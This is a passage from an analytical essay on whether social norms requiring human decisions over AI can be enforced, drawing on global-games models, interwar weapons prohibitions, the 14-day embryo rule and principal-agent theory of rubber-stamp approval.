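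The witnesses can't fix the problem by agreeing to treat everything above 50% as "too much". A witness whose estimate is 51% still knows it isn't 90%, and she has a reason to use that knowledge. Adding more witnesses doesn't fix it either. A witness whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off should consider every number of fellow punishers, from none of the others to all of them, equally likely. She will be indifferent between punishing and not punishing only if the payoffs happen to balance across those cases.

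The mathematics comes from global games, which economists use to study events like bank runs and currency attacks. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe them as games in which each player sees a noisy signal of the state of the world. If acting is more attractive when others act too, such games often have only one equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would want to depart from alone. A typical application has a threshold, such as the level of weakness at which speculators attack a currency.

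Thresholds survive there because the state directly affects the payoffs, since attacking a weak currency is more profitable than attacking a strong one. One threshold can also survive in Hoffman and colleagues' model if they make punishing worse violations more rewarding. But its position depends on how quickly the rewards rise, and it may be far from the level that people would choose. One threshold is also possible in principle if moderate violations are much more common than very small or very large ones, but in the simulations even that one drifted away.

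I suspect this is the assumption that matters most for AI, since people may well find it more satisfying to condemn an agency that has replaced all its officials with software than one that has replaced half.

 If so, some degree-based norm could last, though not necessarily a useful one.

### Misjudging who decided

A categorical norm escapes the unravelling because nobody is ever just barely over the line. Suppose the norm is to punish decisions that no human made. Each witness either sees a violation or doesn't, and is wrong with some probability ε, the misclassification rate. A share q of all decisions really are violations. The norm holds if a witness who sees a violation is confident enough that the other saw one too, and a witness who sees none is confident enough that the other saw none. Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later version of the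 same work, combine the two requirements. Let v be the share of all decisions that a witness takes for violations, rightly or wrongly, so that v = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε. The condition is then

1 − ε(1 − ε)/v ≥ p ≥ ε(1 − ε)/(1 − v).

The left side is the chance that the other witness saw a violation given that you saw one, and the right side is the same chance given that you didn't.

Suppose that no human made 200 of 1,000 decisions (q = 0.2), and that each witness misjudges 5% of cases. A witness will correctly flag 190 of the 200 violations and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 decisions that a human did make, for a total of 230. The other witness will flag about 182 of those 230, or 79%. This is above the threshold p of 67%, so the first witness punishes when she sees a violation. When she doesn't see one, the chance that the other witness did is only 6%, so she abstains. Any p between 6% and 79%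 will therefore support the norm.

Suppose witnesses now misjudge 10% of cases. A witness flags 180 real violations and 80 innocent decisions, and the other witness agrees on 170 of these 260, or 65%. That is just below the 67% threshold, so the first abstains. The norm fails because witnesses are worse at telling who decided, though the definition of a violation is as sharp as before.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of q, keeping p at two thirds. The middle columns give the chance that the second witness agrees with the first that there was a violation. The inputs are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real agencies.

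| Share of decisions no human made | 1% misjudged | 5% misjudged | 10% misjudged | Norm holds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 2.5% misjudged |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 9.4% misjudged |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 21% misjudged |

When violations are rare, most apparent violations are false alarms, and a witness can't count on anyone else having seen the same thing. A norm that works makes violations rare, so the better it works, the more accurate witnesses need to be. The nuclear taboo can meet this requirement because a nuclear explosion leaves very little doubt about what kind of weapon caused it. But a letter refusing someone a disability payment looks the same whether or not an official considered the claim.

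Reducing what people lose when they punish alone would also help. With b at 2 and p at 0.5, the norm in the middle row holds when witnesses misjudge 10% of cases, because 65% agreement is enough. Protection for whistleblowers, or a funder willing to pay a campaign group's legal costs, could reduce that loss without making anyone better informed.

The formula treats the two kinds of mistake as equally likely, which is probably wrong for AI. If an official's signature makes a machine's decision look human, outsiders will mostly miss violations and seldom see one where there is none. With no false alarms, a witness who detects a violation knows that it is real, and the norm holds as long as each witness catches at least two thirds of violations. But if each catches exactly two thirds, both catch the same violation only 44% of the time. The norm then holds but often fails to protect anyone, because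 more than half of violations escape joint punishment.

The formula also assumes that witnesses make their mistakes independently. If both look only for a signature on the form, they will make the same mistakes and always agree. The norm then holds at any misclassification rate, but people are enforcing a norm about signatures. The Chinese pilots who touched down on North Korean airstrips relied on a signal like this.

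Evidence about who decided may also be a matter of degree. An outsider might learn that officials spent an average of 40 seconds on each case. If she treats anything under a minute as no human decision, she is again using a cut-off on a scale, and at 59 seconds she has the same doubts about the other witness as before. Yoeli and colleagues prove, for a broad class of signals, that a cut-off holds only if p lies between a witness's confidence that the other will punish when her own signal is at the cut-off and her confidence when it is just above. The cut-off can hold for many values of p if her confidence jumps a lot between those two points, but for only one if it doesn't jump.

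A line around human decisions would therefore probably work better if agencies fell into two distinct groups, one where officials spend twenty minutes on a case and one where they spend a few seconds. Few witnesses would then estimate a time near the cut-off. If agencies are spread evenly between those times, the norm won't work as a categorical one, even if people call it that.

### Scales with a few steps

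Many proposed lines for AI use scales with a limited number of steps, such as the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank defined for undersea vehicles. Hoffman and colleagues also cover such scales. With ten equally likely levels, and witnesses who may be off by one level either way, a line in the middle of the scale can hold when p is between 0.33 and 0.67. With twenty levels and errors of up to two, p has to be between 0.40 and 0.60. With a hundred levels and errors of up to ten, the range narrows to 0.48 to 0.52.

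In each case the range is ½ ± 1/[2(2k + 1)], where k is the largest number of levels by which a witness can be wrong. Theorem 3 in the supplement to the later version gives a range twice as wide, ½ ± 1/(2k + 1), because its proof counts the full probability that two witnesses see the same level where it should count half. Under the wider range, a line on the ten-level scale could survive with p as high as 0.83. The draft's simulations support the narrower range, since the norm held at p = 0.67 and broke down at 0.8.

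When a line is away from the ends of the scale, the formula depends on how many levels a witness might be off by, not on the total number of levels. Adding finer levels does harm if it leaves outsiders unsure between more levels.

Suppose people wanted to draw the line between level 5 (a human must approve) and level 6 (a human may object), and outsiders could always judge an agency's level to within one. With the payoffs used so far, p is exactly two thirds, which is the limit at which the norm can hold. If outsiders could be wrong by two levels, the norm would fail. So a line between approving and not objecting could work, but only if outsiders can see fairly well how an agency works, or if people don't mind punishing alone too much.

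### One protester or ten

Yoeli and colleagues tested whether people's moral judgements match the model's predictions. They recruited 501 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, and gave each five short stories. In one story, a government's police executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders. In the control version, rumours of executions proved unsubstantiated. Each respondent read only one version of each story.

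For each question, the researchers estimated the jump from no violation to the smallest violation, and the average change with each further step. The estimates appear to be in standard deviations, since they are similar in size for a fine of up to $1 million and a prison sentence in years.

| Story and question | Jump to the smallest violation | Change per further step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 protesters executed: how morally wrong? | 1.38 | 0.00 |
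| 1 to 10 protesters executed: should allies denounce it? | 1.48 | 0.01 |
| Theft of goods worth $2 to $20: how morally wrong? | 2.28 | 0.03 |
| Theft of goods worth $2 to $20: hours of community service? | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| Invasion of an island with 1,000 to 10,000 people: defend it? | 1.06 | 0.04 |

The tenth execution made no detectable difference to how wrong people thought the government was. The island result has the steepest slope of these. It is small but statistically significant, and over nine steps it adds up to about a third of the initial jump.

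Respondents also expected punishment to work categorically. They thought the government was more likely to kill protesters again if its allies did nothing than if the allies denounced it, and the size of this difference didn't depend on how many people it had killed.

A simpler explanation for the flat slopes is that each respondent saw only one number. Someone who reads only about four executions has nothing to compare them with, and may give the strongest answer available simply because police executed peaceful protesters. In Allison and colleagues' experiment, where respondents compared strikes side by side, approval fell as the death toll rose. The number of executions in Yoeli and colleagues' story also varies only within a narrow range, and answers might well differ between ten executions and ten thousand.

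A rival account explains categorical norms by how people think. *A cognitive approach to learning, monitoring, and shifting social norms* (2024), a review article, classifies norms by what an observer must do to monitor them. For a categorical norm, such as a taboo, she must notice whether someone did a certain thing. For a scale-sensitive norm, she must judge how much of it they did, and for a history-sensitive norm, she must gather evidence across a sequence of actions. On this account, some norms may be more resilient because they are easier to monitor, whether or not people punish together.

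History-sensitive norms are a worry for AI because an observer can't tell from a single approval whether an official would have approved anything the machine recommended. The observer would need to see a long run of cases, including how often the official rejected or changed a recommendation. People who want the human to have real authority may therefore have to monitor the official's decisions over time, even though "a human makes the final decision" sounds like a categorical norm.

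Hoffman and colleagues accept that norms rely on categories partly because categories are easier to notice and communicate. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because categorical norms persist even when the stakes are high and people think hard. Their example is the battle of Iwo Jima in the Second World War, where President Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that chemical weapons would be more effective or humane than conventional ones. Hoffman and colleagues also predict that people pay more attention to degrees when they act alone than when they enforce a norm with others, a difference that the ease of noticing and communicating categories doesn't obviously explain.

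Yoeli and colleagues tried to test this with a game played by 578 people. A player called the Roller chose between two dice. The fair die had three sides that would cost the Roller money and three that would cost a partner money. The unfair die had five sides that would cost the partner money and one that would cost the Roller money. The partner stood to lose either 25 or 50 cents of a 50-cent bonus. Some participants read how a Roller had treated someone else, and could spend up to 15 cents to reduce that Roller's bonus by three times as much. Others played the partner, and could pay to leave the game before the roll.

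The size of the possible loss had a larger effect on how much people paid to leave than on how much they paid to punish (interaction = 0.35, p = 0.025). Unfairness affected both, so punishers weren't ignoring the Roller's behaviour. These results fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism behind it. People who paid to leave were protecting their own money, and almost anyone will pay more to avoid losing 50 cents than 25, whereas punishers were responding to a stranger's loss. Punishers also acted alone, so they didn't have to guess what a second witness would do. At most, the experiment suggests that people carry habits from group punishment into private decisions. A better test would give two punishers the payoffs in the model and vary only whether each needed the other.

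The mathematical result is more certain than the psychology. It is a proof about which norms can last when people punish violations only if others do too, and the experiments leave open how many real norms work this way.

A categorical norm can still be a bad one. Hoffman and colleagues also apply the result to the American South under racial segregation, where the "one drop" rule made a cruel norm easier to enforce by defining race as a category regardless of skin tone.

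### When degrees can work

Degree-based norms can last if one of the model's conditions fails.

If witnesses observe the quantity without error, each knows what the other saw, and there is no doubt to start the unravelling. This is rarely realistic for AI, though a few quantities come close, such as the number of officials an agency employs, which everyone can count.

Witnesses can also bind themselves beforehand. Two governments might sign a treaty that forces each to impose sanctions whenever its own estimate passes 1%. A government with an estimate of 1.01% would still prefer to wait, but it would have given up that option. But the commitment has to be credible, and governments whose estimates are close to the line are the most tempted to back out.

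Some enforcers can act alone. A person can refuse to date anyone shorter than she is, whether or not others do the same. The US Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company whose emissions push pollution above a set level without needing other agencies to sue too. A regulator with similar powers could require officials to spend at least ten minutes on each refusal and fine an agency whose average was nine. That would be an ordinary law with a numerical threshold, and it could work without anybody feeling revulsion. But it would depend on the regulator's budget and independence, which a taboo in principle doesn't.

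Finally, people can enforce a threshold on a continuous quantity if a public result replaces their private estimates. Hoffman and colleagues imagine a norm among Harvard students of wearing flip-flops only when the digital thermometer over Harvard Square reads 95 degrees or more. Everyone sees the same reading, so each student knows what the others saw. France and the United States could likewise enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to reviewing all the estimates together at the United Nations.

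The thermometer doesn't have to be accurate. If it reads two degrees too high, the students will wear flip-flops at 93 and still agree with one another.

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, build a theory of legal order around a public verdict of this kind. In their model, two buyers deal with the same seller, and no court or police force can punish the seller for cheating, so the buyers can only stop buying for a while. Say that the price is 100 and that the seller can save 55 by delivering something worthless, so an honest sale earns it 45. Say also that it values next period's profits at 90% of this period's. Losing one buyer for a period then costs the seller 40.5 in today's terms, which is less than the 55 it saves by cheating. Losing both costs 81, so the buyers can deter cheating only if they both stop buying.

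The buyers have difficulty because "cheating" has no obvious boundary. A delivery can be a day late, or slightly below the quality one of them expected, and each buyer judges this by private standards that the other can't reproduce. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a supreme court could do this without having to punish anyone. The buyers need only the institution's answer, so the facts can be as complicated as the institution can handle.

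This weakens the claim that a taboo on delegating to AI needs a line that everyone can see for themselves. People may only need to see the same verdict, which an audit with a public finding might provide. The audit could then measure matters of degree, such as how long officials spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software.

People still have to be willing to act on a verdict. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer loses something by joining a boycott, and she joins to show that she still considers the arrangement worth keeping. She will join only if she expects the institution's rulings to protect her too, so they argue that its rules must be general, stable and open to new kinds of complaint. If one of the two buyers keeps dealing with a seller the institution has ruled against, the other concludes that joint punishment has ended, and the seller can then cheat them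 both.

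## Whether clearer prohibitions have lasted longer

If people need a clear line to coordinate punishment, clear prohibitions should have lasted longer than vague ones. Clarity is neither necessary nor sufficient, since some vague prohibitions have lasted and some clear ones have not. It is harder to tell whether clarity makes a prohibition more likely to last, because governments don't assign clear and vague rules at random.

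### Gas, submarines and bombers

Between the two world wars, governments tried to limit three kinds of warfare. In *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro (1997) scored each of the resulting norms on three qualities. Specificity is how well people have defined and understood what the norm forbids. Durability is how long the norm has been in force and how it has held up against challenges. Concordance is how widely governments accept the norm in treaties and diplomacy.

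The norm against poison gas was the simplest. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war and listed no permitted targets or quantities.

The submarine rules, which Germany accepted in 1936, were more complicated. A submarine's crew could not sink a merchant ship until they had moved its passengers and crew to a place of safety. The ship's lifeboats counted as safe only if the sea was calm enough and land or another vessel was close. A ship that kept refusing to stop, or resisted a search, lost this protection.

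The most detailed rules on bombing were a 1923 draft that never became a treaty. It allowed raids on military objectives but not raids meant to terrorise civilians, so bombing the same street could be lawful or unlawful depending on the attacker's purpose.

| Norm | Specificity | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| No poison gas | Very high | The main European belligerents did not use it against each other's forces |
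| Limits on submarine attacks | Medium | Collapsed almost at once |
| Limits on bombing cities | Low | Lasted some months |

Ranking the three norms by specificity correctly identifies the one that lasted longest but reverses the other two, since the vague limits on bombing outlasted the more specific ones on submarines. Three norms are too few to prove much, because a random ranking would put at least two of the three pairs in the right order half the time.

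The submarine rules failed on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, when a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's commander had orders to follow the rules but apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship. Within a few months German crews had orders not to rescue survivors, and in December 1941 the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but left those breaches out of his sentence because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way.

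The limits on bombing lasted longer, but only between some countries. German aircraft bombed Warsaw in September 1939, but the British and German air forces mostly spared each other's cities until May 1940. That month, the British cabinet authorised raids on the industrial Ruhr just after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam.

Clarity isn't the only reason the gas norm survived either. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. The line was just as clear in those wars, but the victims could not retaliate with gas, whereas Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his planners to consider gas attacks on Germany and scorned moral objections. The planners advised against the attacks on military grounds, including the risk of retaliation.

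Legro found that military culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight, predicted outcomes better than the overall strength of the norm did. Each of his eight cases concerned one country's behaviour under one of the norms. Culture predicted the outcome in seven cases and the strength of the norm in 3.5, counting a partial match as a half. The German navy had come out of the First World War convinced that submarines should attack merchant shipping, and Britain's air force had built its identity around the long-range bomber. Gas suited neither country's preferred way of fighting.

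This comparison is somewhat unfair to norms, because a prohibition can shape military culture. Officers who expect never to receive permission to use gas have little reason to train with it or build a career on it. Twenty years later their service may regard gas as a nuisance, and a researcher would then credit the culture with restraint that the prohibition had helped to produce. Legro concludes that norms matter, though often less than their proponents argued and not in the ways they supposed.

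### Simple bans and the weapons governments can spare

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth are more optimistic about clarity. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), they compare past attempts to limit weapons that succeeded with those that failed. They argue that an agreement has to be desirable, which depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value, and feasible, which depends partly on clarity. A complete ban tends to do better than a rule that allows a weapon in some circumstances, because soldiers and governments under pressure can tell whether they, and their enemy, are complying. Schelling had made the same point about gas. A rule allowing "some gas" would require further negotiation over how much, where and against whom, which "no gas" does not.

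The interwar norms on gas, submarines and bombing are a good fit for the idea that clearer prohibitions last longer. Only gas was banned completely, while the rules on submarines and bombing allowed their use but restricted the targets.

But simple bans could last longer even if their simplicity has no effect, because governments may accept them mainly for weapons they can do without and insist on exceptions for the ones they need. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. "No submarines" would have been as clear as "no gas", but France and other naval powers wanted to keep theirs, so negotiators tried to regulate how crews used them instead. The 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently has largely held, but that may be because armies have plenty of other ways to disable a soldier.

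A better test would be a clear ban on something governments badly want. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines comes fairly close, because its members promise never to use such mines under any circumstances. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* lists landmines, cluster munitions and incendiaries among the weapons whose prohibitions not all countries have adopted. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it. They cited the threat from Russia, which had led them to think they needed mines, and none of them complained that the ban was unclear.

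### Marshall's proposal

A taboo can also fail to restrain someone who understands it perfectly well. In 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt publicly promised that the United States would not use gas first. In late May 1945, with American troops still fighting on Okinawa and an invasion of Japan planned for the autumn, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, suggested using gas against pockets of Japanese resistance. He argued that gas was no less humane than the phosphorus and flamethrowers already in use, and that American troops need not use it on civilians.

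*Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) explains the proposal with psychological research showing that people's reactions to a trade-off depend on what they have to weigh a protected value against. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), participants read about a hospital administrator who could either save a dying boy or save the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of an administrator who chose the boy after long reflection than of one who chose him at once, because even considering the money was offensive. When the choice was between two dying boys, they thought better of the administrator who reflected for longer. The first kind of choice is a taboo trade-off, and the second, between two things people hold sacred, is a tragic one.

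Marshall weighed the prohibition on gas against his duty to keep his soldiers alive. That made his choice tragic, whereas wanting to use gas because it was cheap would have been a taboo trade-off. Dolan argues that a tragic conflict can stop a taboo from constraining an individual. Whether a government then breaks the taboo may depend on how far other decision makers and the wider society see the same conflict. The United States did not use gas, and Japan surrendered before the planned invasion. The case is therefore much better evidence of how one man came to propose breaking the taboo than of what leads a state to break it.

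Marshall challenged the reason for the line when he compared gas with flamethrowers. Everyone in the discussion could tell gas from fire, but he didn't think the difference should matter when soldiers' lives were at stake.

The same conflict could easily come up at a benefits agency. If managers want to replace officials with software to cut the wage bill, saving money is the only argument against a taboo on delegation. But if sick claimants are waiting nine months for a decision the software could give them tomorrow, managers can present delegation as a duty to those claimants. The line is equally clear in both cases, but much harder to defend in the second.

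### Definitions precise enough to evade

Precise wording doesn't always produce a clear line. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In October 1914 the German army fired shells that contained both an irritant and shrapnel, so spreading gas was not their sole object. The following April, near Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines, without using projectiles. An ordinary observer would have said that the Germans attacked with gas both times. In 1925 negotiators chose much broader wording, which covered gases, similar liquids and any comparable device.

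The law on mercenaries is full of such gaps. Sarah Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries: Strong Norm, Weak Law*, examines why governments that condemned mercenaries wrote such ineffective rules against them. The main definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A person is a mercenary only if all six of these conditions hold:

- somebody recruited them specially to fight in an armed conflict;
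- they take a direct part in the fighting;
- their motive is essentially private gain, and one side has promised them substantially more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank;
- they are neither a citizen of a country in the conflict nor a resident of territory that one side controls;
- they don't belong to the armed forces of either side;
- no other country sent them on official duty as a member of its own forces.

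Each condition is fairly specific, but each can be evaded. A government can enlist foreign fighters in its own army. A company can describe its staff as trainers or guards. A fighter can claim to believe in the cause, and a prosecutor would have to prove that he doesn't.

Percy argues that the law on mercenaries is weak partly because of the norm behind it, and that its weakness doesn't show that governments cared little about the issue. People object to mercenaries because they fight for money instead of for a cause. Negotiators therefore wrote the motive into the definition, although motives are very hard for an outsider to check. Governments also wanted to protect arrangements they considered respectable, such as foreigners serving in a regular army.

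If Percy is right, a norm can last without being clear. People kept despising mercenaries, and companies that sold military services kept rejecting the name, although nobody could say exactly who counted as a mercenary.

A vague norm that almost anyone can avoid may sustain disapproval for a long time without stopping much of the conduct people disapprove of. The Wagner Group, a Russian private army, fought in Syria, several African countries and Ukraine. The Russian government denied any connection with it for years, until Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the state had fully funded it. The denials suggest that the government still wanted to avoid the stigma of using mercenaries. But most of Wagner's fighters in Ukraine were Russian citizens and therefore not mercenaries under the 1977 definition.

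A norm about AI could have the same problem as the condition about motive. People often value a human decision because someone really considered the case. If the norm's definition of a human decision requires this, outsiders will have to establish what an official was thinking.

### Everyone can count to 14

The "14-day rule" on embryo research, by contrast, was chosen because it is easy to check. It allows scientists to study a human embryo in the laboratory for up to two weeks after fertilisation. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984, and it became British law in 1990. Most other countries that permit embryo research have adopted it too.

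The number is based on the appearance of the primitive streak, a band of cells that forms at about two weeks and marks the future axis of the body. After that the embryo can normally no longer split into twins, which some people take as the beginning of an individual. British law forbids research once the streak has appeared, and treats it as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting any time in storage. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, says the strictly correct name would be the "primitive streak rule". But an inspector can enforce the 14-day limit without looking for a streak, because the dates are in the laboratory's records.

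BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock explaining that the committee chose a number because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". She also said that the committee hadn't picked the number at random. A different number might have been just as defensible, but the committee needed one that left no room for argument about compliance.

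An embryo's age is continuous, so a limit on it is a degree-based norm. The limit can last because everyone who reads the records works out the same age, and because a regulator that issues licences can act alone.

The rule was also easy to follow at first, so its early record of compliance is weak evidence that clear prohibitions last. For more than 25 years, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out, scientists had no prospect of keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory past the limit. That changed in 2016, when two teams reported keeping embryos alive for 12 to 13 days before destroying them to comply with the rule. In a commentary published alongside the experiments, Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston wrote that the rule had worked "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it".

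The rule's first 25 years therefore provide almost no evidence about whether clarity makes people comply, but the years since 2016 provide better evidence. In a 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that laboratories now destroy embryos at the limit because the law requires it, no longer because the embryos would die anyway. Scientists who would like to continue are obeying the rule.

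They are also asking for a different limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research and opened the way for case-by-case review. The British regulator has since recommended extending the limit, and the bioethicist whose argument BioEdge describes wants 28 days. A 28-day limit is as easy to count as a 14-day one, so ease of counting is no reason to prefer 14.

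Some of the public seems willing to consider extending the 14-day limit. PET's *Public open to doubling of 14 day limit on embryo research* reports that many participants in a dialogue agreed they could support an extension for the sake of health and fertility if regulation stayed strong. The charity PET (Progress Educational Trust) isn't a neutral source, because its director sees longer embryo culture as the only way to learn certain things about early development. Even so, people who would accept an extra fortnight for medical benefits are treating the limit as a good regulation rather than a taboo.

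The limit was still in force in Britain in early December 2026, when the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* invited readers to consider three possible futures for it. The council's review is meant to set out the options for the government without recommending one. Only Parliament can change the limit, so for now embryologists obey it even though it is contested.

### Rules written before the technology is in use

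Norms set before a technology is in use tend to be vague, because nobody knows yet which uses will matter. The Hague conference of 1899 also banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature". The delegates had to guess what those methods would be and limited the ban to five years. When it came up for renewal in 1907, Germany and France were among the powers that didn't sign. By 1914 aircraft had become useful, and the two countries were free to drop bombs from them.

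On this argument, we would expect a norm on AI to be vague, since the systems it most needs to cover may not exist yet. The 14-day limit on embryo research is a partial counterexample, because the Warnock committee wrote an exact rule more than 30 years before anyone could come close to breaking it. However, the rule is exact only for the case the committee had in mind, an embryo with a known starting date.

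Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that imitate an embryo's early development. These are made without fertilising an egg, so there is no natural day on which to start counting, and they fall outside the British limit. A voluntary code of practice has covered them since 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics expects that they may come to resemble real embryos more closely, and might even become able to feel pain. It still considers regulating them as embryos disproportionate, and notes that a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia. It wants the law to treat these structures separately, with their own red lines, such as a ban on implanting one in a person or an animal for reproduction.

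A rule that an official must approve every refusal of a disability payment could age in the same way. The rule is exact about refusals, but suppose the agency's software selects which claimants receive repeated demands for more evidence, and many of them give up. The agency has refused none of them, so an official has no decision to approve, even though the software has determined who goes without the money.

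### What clarity changes

A clear prohibition didn't stop Italy from using gas in Ethiopia, or keep five European countries in the landmine treaty. The long disapproval of mercenaries suggests that a norm can also last without a clear line, at least if it mostly affects what people will admit to. How much a government wants the forbidden thing, what its armed forces are used to doing and whether the victim can retaliate all seem to matter at least as much as clarity. The nuclear taboo has a very clear line, but for most of the time it has existed, deterrence has also discouraged countries from using nuclear weapons.

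Clarity may have more effect on how people break a prohibition than on how long it lasts. Churchill and Marshall could not use gas and call it something else, so each had to raise the idea with colleagues who could object. Finland and its neighbours had to give formal notice before they could lay mines, and embryologists have to persuade Parliament. When a violation needs permission, opponents have a chance to refuse. Under the vaguer rules, a submarine commander could decide for himself that the ship in his periscope was armed, and a government could hire foreign fighters by enlisting them, without asking anyone. This pattern comes from a handful of cases not chosen to test it, and a determined government can still break a clear rule openly, as Italy did.

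For a norm about AI, this would be a modest but useful benefit. A clear requirement of human approval may force an agency that wants to remove its officials to say so publicly, though it won't make the agency want to keep them. The agency could still avoid saying so if the wording allows an easier workaround, most obviously keeping the officials and having them approve everything.

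## How human approval turns into a rubber stamp

An agency can keep all its officials and still require one of them to approve every refusal, while the officials gradually stop deciding anything. No manager has to order this or even want it. The approvals become rubber stamps, meaning that the officials would approve whatever the AI recommended. On paper, these approvals look the same as those from an official who read the file and agreed with the AI.

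Economists explained how this happens in the 1990s, with human subordinates in mind.

### Why a boss approves what she hasn't checked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes how people can keep formal authority over a decision while someone else gains real authority over it. Shareholders have limited control over the board they elect, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their own divisions propose. The paper attributes this to differences in information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will let it stand if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

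The model has a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates and makes recommendations. At a benefits agency, the principal would be the official and the agent would be the AI. They face several options that look alike until someone investigates. At least one is very bad, so a principal who has learned nothing won't pick one herself. She learns what every option is worth with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. She gains B from her best option and an average of αB from the agent's favourite, where α measures how closely their interests agree. In the simplest version, α is the probability that the same option is best for both.

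There are three possible outcomes.

- The principal is informed, with probability E. She chooses her best option, whatever the agent recommends.
- Only the agent is informed, with probability (1 − E)e. He recommends his favourite, and she approves it because αB is better than nothing.
- Neither is informed, and nothing happens.

The agent has real authority in the second case. The principal approves because she knows of no better option, not because she is lazy or foolish.

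How often she is informed depends on how hard she tries. Learning costs her g(E), which rises more and more steeply as she approaches certainty, so her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

Checking a little more gives her a better chance of B, but she would have had eαB anyway by relying on the agent. She therefore stops where the cost of a little more checking equals the difference:

g′(E) = B(1 − eα).

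The better the agent's advice, the less she gains by checking it.

### The same office with better software

Suppose B is 1 and the cost of checking is E²/2. The condition then becomes E = 1 − eα. The table compares an office whose AI often fails to find an answer with one whose AI nearly always finds one and nearly always prefers the same option as the official. The middle rows assume the simplest version of α.

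| | e = 0.5, α = 0.8 | e = α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the official finds out for herself (E) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| AI's real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Of 1,000 recommendations, those she would reject if informed | 200 | 50 |
| Those she does reject | 120 | 5 |
| Those she approves anyway | 80 | 45 |
| Her expected payoff | 0.58 | 0.91 |

Formal authority is the same in both columns because the official can overrule the AI in every case. A visitor to the office would see her approving decisions in both. But the AI's real authority rises from a fifth to six sevenths.

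The shift from one column to the other has no visible threshold. If e and α rise together, the AI's real authority is 0.34 when both are 0.7, 0.51 when both are 0.8 and 0.73 when both are 0.9. It passes a half just before both reach 0.8, but no event in the office marks that point. A norm against letting AI decide "too much" would have to set a limit somewhere on this curve, and witnesses would have to estimate from outside whether an office had passed it.

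The curve is smooth partly because of the cost function. Opening a file may take some effort, however little of it the official reads. If that fixed effort is 0.02 on the model's scale, she keeps checking until e and α reach about 0.89 and then stops completely, so her chance of finding out for herself drops from 20% to zero. An official who opens files differs in kind from one who doesn't, but the change happens in private, probably at a different time for each official, and the signature on the decision stays the same.

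In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent also chooses how hard to work. A subordinate puts in more effort when his boss interferes less, because his proposals are more likely to go through, so it can be worth giving up some control. A finished AI system doesn't try harder when an official leaves it alone, so holding e fixed is a reasonable simplification here, at least until the developer releases a new version.

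A more serious gap is that the model includes only the official's stake in the decision, B, and a benefits claimant's stake may be much larger. If the official cares half as much about getting a case right, she checks half as much, and in the first column E falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The claimant would want more checking but has no say in it.

Employers could pay officials to care more, but this gets expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. Suppose that reading a file properly takes effort that an official values at $5, and that she earns a bonus for each error she catches. To make careful reading worth her while, the bonus has to be at least $100 if one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and $5,000 if one in 1,000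 is wrong. An employer may reasonably decide to accept the occasional failure, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps reviewers attentive. More hopefully, Bastani and Cachon suggest using AI whose failures are predictable, so that reviewers know which cases need their attention.

### Fourteen seconds a claim

Officials may also stop checking because they have no time. Five officials who each work eight hours a day without breaks have 2,400 minutes between them. If 1,000 claims arrive each day, they can spend 2.4 minutes on each, enough to read nearly 600 words at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. If 10,000 arrive, they have a little over 14 seconds for each, enough to read fewer than 60 words.

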